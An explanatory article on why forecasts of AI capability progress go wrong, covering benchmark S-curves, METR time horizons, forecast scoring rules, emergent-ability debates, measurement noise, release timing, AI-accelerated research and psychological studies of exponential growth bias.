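# Forecasting errors in estimating the pace of AI capability progress

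## What is being forecast, and how an error is measured

Forecasts of AI progress are predictions of how capable artificial intelligence will be at a later date, or of when it will reach a particular ability. Governments, investors and AI companies all plan around them. Most recent forecasts concern large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can now write software and solve mathematical problems as well as converse. The best known of these models are OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

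Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests of ability, and have sometimes overestimated how much it would be used in ordinary work. A claim that a forecast was wrong is hard to interpret without knowing what the forecaster was predicting and what scale to use to measure the error.

### Four targets

Forecasters may predict a benchmark score, such as the percentage the best system will get on a given test by December. They may predict a time horizon, which measures a system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long those tasks take a person. They may also predict the date of a milestone, such as the first system able to do most paid work as well as a person, or an economic effect, such as the revenue of AI companies or the number of jobs lost.

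Benchmark scores and time horizons measure capability, meaning what a system can do when tested. They don't measure how many people use it or how much it earns. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

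Forecasts in one survey were right and wrong in just this way. The AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and the research organisation Epoch AI analysed the answers. The respondents were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, within a point of the actual 40.7%. They also forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is the latest revenue figure scaled up to a full year. The median forecast was $16 billion, just over half the actual $30.4 billion.

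In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam argued that forecasts which extend the benchmark trend greatly overstate the length of research task that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. If he is right, a forecaster could have predicted the benchmark perfectly and still misjudged the research tasks AI completes at those companies.

### The measures of capability

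A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The frontier is the group of most capable AI systems at a given date, whether or not the public has access to them. A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish one system from another. This usually happens within a few years of the benchmark's release.

Because benchmarks become less useful as models improve, Epoch AI combines many of them into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI counted 41 benchmarks in the index in mid-2026. It compares the results of models that have taken several of the same tests to work out which tests are harder, and gives more credit for doing well on those. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. Those two values are arbitrary, and only differences between scores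 are meaningful. Anthropic computes its own version, AECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, relied on AECI in its study of Anthropic.

The time horizon also comes from METR, which introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and explains the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. Where it lacks reliable human times, it uses estimates. It then has the AI system attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Some forecasts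 use the 80% horizon, which is shorter.

People often misread this number. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, not to how long the system works alone; it usually finishes such tasks several times faster. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

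The measurement is also rough. One of the original researchers, writing for METR (2026), put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The same researcher added that horizons for vision-dependent computer work are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. METR considered any value above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had until the autumn of 2026. Its November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

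The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double if it grows exponentially. It suits revenue and time horizons, which have climbed from seconds to hours since 2019, but not percentage scores, which cannot keep doubling.

### The S-shaped path of a benchmark score

If capability rises steadily, a benchmark score does not. It lies near zero while the tasks are too hard, climbs steeply once the better systems can do some of them, and flattens as it nears the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, describe this path with the equation

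score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the score is 50%. The slope α is large if the tasks are similarly difficult, so that a model that can do some of them can soon do most.

Suppose that α is 1 and a forecaster underestimates capability by one unit. On a very hard benchmark, she might predict 1.8% when the true result is 4.7%, a miss of three points. On a medium-difficulty benchmark, she would predict 38% when the result is 62%, a miss of 24 points. On an easy one, she would predict 95% when the result is 98%, a miss of three points. The same error about capability can therefore make her forecasts look very accurate or very inaccurate, depending on which benchmark she was asked about. In general, the score changes by α × s × (1 − s) for each small unit of capability, where s is the current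 score, so it moves about a fifth as fast at 5% as at 50%.

The AI Digest survey illustrates this. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the median forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. In percentage points, the second miss is nearly twice as large as the first. Converting each score s back through the curve, using ln(s / (1 − s)), gives misses of 0.55 and 0.57 units, which are almost the same size but in opposite directions. This conversion assumes that both benchmarks have the same slope, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Real tests also depart from the ideal curve at the ends, because guessing on four-option questions earns 25% and faulty questions can keep the best possible score below 100%.

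### Scoring a single number

The simplest measure of a point forecast's error is the forecast minus the outcome. This number is hard to judge on its own, so forecasters compare it with the error of a rule that requires no insight. The most basic rule is "no change", which predicts that the value will stay the same as it is today. The table applies this rule to the survey that Epoch AI analysed. The starting values include the results of o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 while forecasts were still coming in.

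| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Error of forecast | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 | −0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 | −9.2 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 | −47 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 | −48.1 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 | −16.7 |
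| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | −$14.4bn | −$25.7bn |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | +1.4 | −0.2 |

The forecasters were more accurate than a forecast of "no change" on every line except the last, where they expected a surge in public worry that did not happen. On SWE-bench Verified they were only slightly more accurate.

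A benchmark score also depends on who runs the test and publishes the result. Some respondents guessed low on Cybench because they thought companies would prefer not to publicize their models' hacking ability, so they misjudged the companies' behavior rather than the models' capability. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

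"No change" is a weak baseline in a field that moves this fast. Trend extrapolation, which assumes the past rate of change will continue, is a much stronger one, but the forecaster has to choose which past period to use. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to frontier capability up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They deliberately chose that date as the worst time to extrapolate from, so the small error is evidence for trend extrapolation.

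Extrapolating the trend predicted revenue poorly. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would grow by a factor of two to three each year. The survey also gave them an out-of-date starting figure, but even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue in fact grew by a factor of about 4.8. Since the trend also underestimated this growth, it would be harsh to blame a forecaster's miss on poor personal judgement.

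### Scoring a probability

For questions with a yes-or-no answer, a careful forecaster gives a probability. The usual penalty is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the probability for each of N questions, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the penalty for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure, so scores from different studies need a check before anyone compares them.)

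The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger from its models in several areas. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models' ability to act autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. The penalties are 0.4² = 0.16, 0.7² = 0.49 and 0.35² = 0.1225. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% to every question. Nearly two thirds of the total penalty comes from the weapons question.

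Another common rule, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats false certainty. A forecaster who declares an event impossible loses one point on that question under the Brier score if the event happens, but infinitely many under the logarithmic score.

Both rules reward honesty. If an event truly has probability q and the forecaster says p, the average Brier penalty works out at

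(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures the forecaster's mistake and is zero only if she reports the true probability. The second comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove. If an event's true probability is 30%, a perfect forecaster will say 30% and receive an average penalty of 0.21. But if the event occurs, her penalty will be 0.49, the same as the survey's median respondent received on the weapons question.

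A single outcome can rarely show whether a forecaster was biased or unlucky, but the forecaster's stated reasons can help. Many respondents wrote that models would not give real help with such weapons to people with little training, and Epoch AI judged that GPT-5.2 probably did meet that standard, so this looks like a true mistake. Without stated reasons, the evidence has to come from many questions, because a biased forecaster repeatedly misses in the same direction. On the five benchmarks in the table, the median was too low four times and too high once, but five tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that lopsided three times in eight. The five results are also not independent, since one advance, such as reasoning models, can raise every score in the same year, so it takes several years of forecasts to show a bias.

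Calibration is measured over many forecasts. About 70% of the events to which someone gives a 70% chance should happen, and about 80% of the ranges they call 80% likely should contain the true value. Some respondents in the survey gave 80% ranges, which contained the result about 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench, and only 58% for revenue. Each of these shares covers many people forecasting a single outcome, which is a much weaker test than one person's record over a hundred questions, but too many respondents were plainly overconfident about revenue. Even perfect calibration doesn't prove insight, since a forecaster can achieve it by giving the historical average for every question.

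### How a small error about the rate becomes a large one

With exponential growth, a quantity that doubles every d months multiplies by 2^(t/d) in t months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. Both rates were respectable assumptions at the time. Over 24 months they lead to very different places:

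- doubling every 7 months: 2^(24/7) ≈ 11 times the starting value
- doubling every 4 months: 2^(24/4) = 64 times the starting value

Over 24 months, a one-hour horizon grows to about eleven hours if it doubles every seven months, and to 64 hours if it doubles every four. A forecaster who assumes seven months when the true figure is four will therefore be too low by a factor of six. The same assumption would make her forecast too low by a factor of 2.4 over 12 months and by more than 14 over 36 months. The error seems smaller when expressed as a date. She expects the 64-hour system after 42 months and it arrives after 24, so her predicted date is a year and a half too late.

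If the starting value is wrong by a factor of two, which is about the usual uncertainty for a measured time horizon, the forecast stays wrong by a factor of two however far ahead it reaches. The error from the rate grows and exceeds this after a little more than nine months. This is one reason the researcher writing for METR cares more about the slope of the long-run trend than about the horizon of any particular model.

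The spread widens further if the rate itself changes. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model of when AI will first be able to take over the work of programmers. One of its settings controls how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last, and there is little data for choosing its value. According to the same METR researcher, changing that setting alone can move the date from 2028 to 2050.

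## Theory: why steady progress can look like a plateau or a jump

Forecasters have to estimate the rate of progress from past results, and a short run of results can mislead them even if the rate never changes. They may see a plateau, a period in which measured frontier capability stops rising or rises much more slowly than before. Or they may see a jump, a gain much larger than expected for that interval from the earlier trend. The S-shaped path of benchmark scores is one cause of both. There are several others, a few of which involve a real change in what AI systems can do.

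### Tasks of many steps

Most useful work consists of many steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a system completes each one with probability p, and any failure ruins the task. The system's chance of finishing is then p^50, which is 0.5% when p is 90% and about 60% when p is 99%. If p rose steadily, someone who checked only whether the task was finished would see almost no change until p passed 90%, and then a rapid rise in the success rate to above 50%.

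| Success per step | Success on a 50-step task | Task length at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 7.7% | 14 steps |
| 98% | 36.4% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 60.5% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 77.8% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 693 steps |

The last column follows from a formula in the work of Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If p^H = s, then the task length H at which a system succeeds with probability s is

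H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For s = 50% and rare errors, H is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task that a system can finish. Cutting the error per step from 1% to 0.5% and then to 0.25% doubles the horizon twice, but it raises the score on a test of single steps only from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75%. Anyone who follows only that test will conclude that progress has nearly stopped. The exponential growth that METR measured in time horizons is therefore compatible with ever-smaller gains per step.

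The formula simplifies by assuming that each step is equally likely to succeed whatever happened before, and that the system never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a very easy task. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

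Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on, partly because models erred more often after seeing their own earlier errors. Models did worse at turn 100 when the researchers inserted more mistakes into the record of previous turns. Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning models did not. Long tasks are even harder for a model with this weakness than the table implies.

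Error correction has the opposite effect. A system that errs on 10% of steps but corrects nine in ten of its mistakes has an effective error rate of 1%. Correction raises its success rate on the 50-step task from 0.5% to 60%, even though the system makes mistakes just as often.

The people who run a test can also create a jump by changing its settings, even if the model stays the same. *Odysseys* (2026) is a benchmark of long web-browsing tasks with a limit of 100 steps. Raising the limit to 200 increased the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed perfectly from 44.5% to 76.5%, with steady gains at the limits in between.

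### All-or-nothing scoring

The same multiplication applies within a single answer when every digit or word must be right to earn credit. Since 2022, researchers have debated whether this explains the sudden gains they see as language models grow.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' results would not predict it. They measured size mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10^22 operations and then improved sharply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while those with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did far better. Wei later compiled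 a list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*.

Flat scores can mislead experts. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same basic design and about eight times as much compute.

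Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rule creates the jumps. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with size, the chance of getting all L tokens right is roughly that probability to the power L. A five-digit answer, written one digit at a time, illustrates the effect:

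| Chance that each digit is right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

When answers are five digits long, each gain of 20 percentage points in per-digit accuracy removes one wrong digit on average. The share of answers with every digit correct hardly changes at first and then rises steeply.

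Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how it is measured, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the same outputs showed no jump. The jump also disappeared when they kept all-or-nothing scoring but added more questions, because the small models turned out to get a few right. These successes are easy to miss on a short test. A model with a true accuracy of 0.5% has a 61% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

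"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which Wei and others had reported emergent abilities. Over 92% of the reported cases appeared under two scoring rules, one for exact matches and one for multiple choice. When Google's LaMDA models were rescored with the Brier score, the jumps in multiple-choice tasks vanished. The paper also induced similar jumps in image models with no known history of sudden gains. These models seemed to acquire an ability abruptly when the scoring rule had a sharp enough cut-off.

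Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledged that exact-match scoring may hide steady gains, and found that small models assigned rising probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. But they thought this explanation incomplete, since jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only has to choose a category.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave a stronger answer in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same body of text and compared them by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. On eight of twelve test sets, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, including MMLU and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. The threshold remained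 when they scored MMLU by the probability the model assigned to the correct option instead of marking answers right or wrong.

Smoother scoring therefore does not remove every threshold, but Du and colleagues found a bend followed by a gradual climb, which is much less dramatic than an ability that appears suddenly. The link between loss and ability also depends on the data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) confirms that models with equal loss have similar abilities, but only when the mix of training text stays the same.

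### Luck in training

A third position is that the jumps are real but partly random. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they cannot tell what a second run would have produced. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times on addition, changing only the random starting values, and then tested them on longer sums than any in the training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that could do the longer sums and those that could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size.

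A series with one model per size could therefore show a jump at a point that depended on luck. The two groups remained under a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule did not create them. Zhao and colleagues found a similar split on MMLU when they reset the last layer of a model with half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and retrained it 80 times. In some runs the model never learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, while a model three times as large learned to do so every time.

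In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of sudden gains in ability inside small language models. They studied five model sizes, with ten training runs from different starting points for each. An ability such as repeating a sequence appeared within a short stretch of training. The timing varied between runs, but was earlier on average in larger models. The gain coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on particular earlier words to predict the next one. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the change, that version gained most of the ability.

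The largest of these models had 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the tasks were narrow. A frontier model learns a huge number of skills. If it learns them at different times, a broad benchmark will average many small jumps into a fairly smooth curve, so sudden learning inside a model need not produce sudden progress at the frontier.

### Predicting an ability in advance

Results from small models often fail to predict how a large one will perform on a given task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated, followed no trend or improved suddenly. Even the predictable cases depended on the experimental set-up. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning,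 showed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another, although both used models trained on the same body of text. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise treats extrapolating task performance as an unsolved problem, even with carefully constructed metrics.

A way round part of the problem comes from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. A small model that scores zero gives a forecaster nothing to extrapolate, so they give it part of a worked solution. With enough help even a weak model gets some answers right, and its accuracy rises smoothly as the hints grow. In its simplest form, their equation is

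accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃),

where C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, the three β values come from fitting the data, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. Because C and H are added together, a given amount of help is worth a fixed multiple of compute. The researchers fit the equation to small models at every level of help, then set H to zero to predict how a large model will do unaided.

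Researchers used models with at most 10^20 training operations to predict the GSM8K score of a model with a thousand times as much compute. Their prediction was within 3 points of the actual 25.9%, while the standard method, which uses only unaided scores, gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, their method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. This is good evidence that many surprising abilities were developing all along, before they showed up in test scores.

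The method needs worked solutions or a stronger model to supply the hints, and it predicts the performance only of larger models made by the same recipe. The main results exclude benchmarks on which every model in a family scored zero, so they provide little evidence about whether the method would raise false alarms.

*Before They Can Solve* (2026) applies a related idea to software agents, which carry out a task over many steps. The researchers used records of successful work by finished agents to test models that had not yet received agent training. Across ten pairs of models, the ranking from this test agreed closely with the later ranking on SWE-bench Verified. A ranking helps a company decide which model to develop further, but it does not predict what score a model will reach or when.

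### Usefulness thresholds

A small gain in capability can make a system worth using. Suppose that a task takes a person 60 minutes, and that she needs 15 minutes to check whether an AI system has done it correctly. If it has failed, she does the task herself. When the system succeeds with probability s, it saves her on average

60s − 15 minutes per task.

She breaks even at s = 25%. If the task has 50 steps, a system with 97% reliability per step completes it 22% of the time, and she loses about two minutes per task. Raising reliability by one percentage point, to 98% per step, raises the completion rate to 36% and saves her about seven minutes per task.

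She starts using the system all at once, even though the time it saves her rises gradually from below zero to above it. Adoption across a whole economy is usually more gradual, because people have different thresholds. A programmer with automatic tests can check a result in seconds, while a lawyer may need hours. Where an undetected mistake is expensive, the required success rate is far above 25%. Adoption will surge only if many people reach their threshold at about the same time. This can happen because the system improves, but also because the price falls or someone builds a better checking tool.

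Sinha and colleagues argue that the length of the tasks a system can complete may be a better guide to its economic value than its scores on short questions, since employers mostly pay people for their time. Their paper does not measure economic value. If they are right, scores on short questions can rise for a long time while few people use the system, then barely move while use grows rapidly. This pattern may have contributed to the AI Digest respondents' low revenue forecasts.

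### Successive methods

So far the underlying skill has improved at a steady rate. It may not, if progress comes from a series of methods that each help slowly at first, then quickly, and then less and less. Adding up their S-curves gives

capability at time t = Σ σ((t − t_k) / w),

where t_k is the midpoint of the k-th method's rise and w sets how long the rise takes. Suppose that each method needs twelve months to go from 10% to 90% of its full effect, which makes w about 2.7 months. If a new method follows every twelve months, the curves overlap and the total is almost a straight line, with a slope that stays between 80% and 121% of its average. If a new method follows only every 24 months, the slope swings between 21% and 220% of its average.

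The flat stretches in the second case look just like the end of progress. Forecasts extrapolated from a flat stretch will be too low, and those extrapolated from a steep stretch will be too high. Averaging over a period that spans several methods would work better, but the record of large language models is short and contains few methods.

Reasoning models are the clearest recent example of a method that produced a real jump. When Sinha and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for an immediate answer, it could not complete even four steps of the running-total task in one go. R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep on three of four capability measures.

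The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best, although Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Companies had not aimed their new training at conditions like WeirdML's, which may explain the steady trend. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and so provide the feedback this training needs. A real jump can therefore be limited to certain kinds of task.

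Such methods also limit what small-scale experiments can predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research in which later training brings out abilities already latent in a model, so models with similar compute perform very differently.

### Noise and irregular releases

Measurement error can hide progress completely over short periods. Suppose that frontier capability rises by exactly 1.25 points a month on an index such as the ECI, or 15 points a year, and that each published score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The error in the difference between two scores is larger than the error in either, because both contribute to it:

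√(2² + 2²) = 2.83 points.

A comparison shows no gain if this error cancels the true improvement. For normally distributed, independent errors, the chances are:

- after one month: 1.25 / 2.83 = 0.44 standard deviations, so 33% of comparisons show no gain
- after three months: 3.75 / 2.83 = 1.33 standard deviations, so 9% show no gain
- after six months: 7.5 / 2.83 = 2.65 standard deviations, so 0.4% show no gain

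About a third of one-month comparisons and a tenth of three-month comparisons would therefore show no gain, falsely suggesting a plateau. Another 19% of one-month comparisons would falsely suggest a jump, with a measured gain of more than 3.75 points, or three months' progress. These figures assume an error of 2 points. If the error were 1 point, 19% of one-month comparisons would show no gain, and hardly any three-month comparisons would.

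Charts of the frontier also distort the trend, because they usually show the best score so far. A lucky result stays on the chart until another model beats it. If one model scores 4 points too high, the true trend takes more than three months to catch up, so progress appears to jump and then plateau.

Irregular releases have a similar effect even without measurement error. If a company's internal models improve by 1.25 points a month but it releases one only every six months, the public sees no change for six months and then a gain of 7.5 points. A three-month delay extends the flat period to nine months and raises the next gain to 11.25 points.

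More frequent releases can also make progress look faster. If the company releases a model every six months, its best public model is on average three months behind its best internal one. If it switches to releasing every two months, the average gap shrinks to one month, and the public frontier gains an extra 2.5 points while it catches up. To guard against this effect, Epoch AI repeated its analysis using straight-line interpolation between successive record scores.

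### Feedback from AI-assisted research

The most consequential argument for real jumps concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. Better systems would help to produce still better ones, and progress would accelerate without any single breakthrough. If AI does a share f of the research work in negligible time and people do the rest at their usual speed, research as a whole goes faster by a factor of

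1 / (1 − f).

Research is twice as fast at f = 50%, 2.5 times as fast at 60%, five times at 80% and ten times at 90%. Raising f by ten percentage points therefore adds 0.5 to the speedup factor when f starts at 50%, but 5 when it starts at 80%. If automation rose steadily, its effect would be modest for a long time and very large near the end, so a forecaster who judged by the early effect would badly underestimate the later one.

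Speeding up AI research would speed up capability progress by a smaller factor, because some of that progress comes from growth in training compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability has risen by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They attribute about 0.3 of those units to better methods rather than more training compute, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. If research went twice as fast and compute kept growing as before, capability would rise by about 0.85 units a year, roughly 1.5 times the present rate. If research went ten times as fast, capability would rise by about 3.25 units a year, roughly six times the present rate.

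Experiments need computing power, so even these figures may be too high. They may also be too low, since the formula counts only the time AI saves and not any better ideas it contributes. The argument makes a real acceleration plausible but does not show when one would begin.

### Telling an apparent jump from a real one

Noise, irregular releases and the choice of scoring rule make steady progress look like a jump, while new methods and research feedback produce real jumps. Tasks with many steps fall in between, because the system's skill at each step improves smoothly but the number of long tasks it can finish surges. Whether this counts as a jump depends on whether the forecaster was predicting skill at each step or the number of long tasks finished.

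| Mechanism | What changes suddenly | Data that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of many steps | Success on long tasks | Success rates per step and at several task lengths |
| All-or-nothing scoring | The published score | Partial credit for the same answers; a longer test |
| Luck in training | The ability of one model | Several training runs at each size |
| Usefulness threshold | Use and revenue | Capability scores for the same months |
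| New method | Capability | Models with and without the method at equal compute |
| Noise | One measured score | Repeated tests; comparisons over six months or more |
| Irregular releases | The public frontier | Dates and scores of unreleased models |
| Research feedback | The pace of research | Gains that keep growing over several periods |

Outsiders can easily get some of this, such as partial-credit scores on an open benchmark, but they can rarely get scores for unreleased models. Nobody trains a frontier model several times to measure how much its scores vary by chance.

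While a jump is under way, it is especially hard to tell whether new methods or research feedback caused it. After a new method, capability should return to a roughly straight line, perhaps a steeper one, whereas feedback should make each period's gain larger than the last. Epoch AI compared eight curves, including one that reaches infinity at a finite date, by how well each predicted later results. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best overall. But several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the data were not enough to determine the rate of growth.

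Ho and colleagues tested how soon an analyst could detect a real acceleration by simulating benchmark results in which capability suddenly began to rise twice as fast. With moderate noise, their method detected the acceleration within two to three months, but it also detected one in 38% of simulations that contained none. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, fewer than a quarter of its detections would be correct. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to prompt further investigation and combining it with other evidence.

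## Controlled experiments on how people judge growth and AI's help

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied extrapolation by asking people to continue series of numbers for which the experimenters know the correct answer. These series usually contain no noise or irregular releases, yet people still get the answers badly wrong. More recent experiments have tested people's estimates of how much a tool helps its user, which are also used in forecasts of AI.

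### Exponential growth bias

In 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people several yearly values of a fast-growing index and asked them to predict a later value by intuition. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives the example of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for the years 1971 to 1975. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the best prediction for 1980 is 22,026. Nine in ten of Wagenaar and Sagaria's subjects gave less than half the correct value. Psychologists call this error exponential growth bias.

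The subjects seemed to multiply by the same factor at every step, which is the right rule, but their factor was much too small. If the true factor is e^b, people in Wagenaar and Sagaria's model use

αe^(βb).

Here β is the share of the exponent that people take into account, and α reflects their willingness to give large estimates. Both would be 1 for someone with perfect intuition. For most people, β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. If α is 1, these values imply a prediction for 1980 of about 400 from the numbers and 180 from the graph. Experience mainly raised α, so experienced people gave larger estimates without following the rate of growth much more closely.

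In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found that people underestimated exponential growth more when they saw more data points. They gave 128 psychology students the same curves with three, five or seven points. Some saw 3, 20 and 148, for example, while others saw 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76 and 148. The students had to extend the series over a further period as long as the one shown, which gives a correct answer of about 8,100. The equations they fitted to the responses imply typical answers of about 780 for three points, 440 for five and 320 for seven. Wagenaar and Timmers think that people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring numbers, which shrink as the points get closer together. If the effect carries over to AI, people would make lower forecasts from a chart of many small upgrades than from a chart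 of a few large ones.

Students predicted more accurately when the series fell instead of rising. Timmers and Wagenaar asked them to extend falling series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, where the correct prediction for 1980 is 3. About a quarter answered accurately, and the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. They did better partly because the answer must lie between zero and the last number shown, which leaves less room for error. Many rising quantities have a falling counterpart. For example, as the crime rate rises, the time between crimes falls. For AI systems that work through many steps, the error rate per step is a falling counterpart to the length of task they can finish.

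### Charts, arithmetic and doubling times

A logarithmic chart spaces values by ratio rather than by difference, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. This should make growth easier to extrapolate, because people are good at extending straight lines. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) reports that its 521 participants extrapolated linear trends accurately but underestimated noisy exponential ones.

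Logarithmic charts seem to help people make predictions, but they may also make it harder to read what has already happened. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 volunteers saw the first 20 days of a hypothetical epidemic and estimated the number of cases on day 30. Their underestimates were worst on ordinary linear charts. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) likewise found that linear charts misled people predicting future growth, but that people made more errors describing a graph when its scale was logarithmic.

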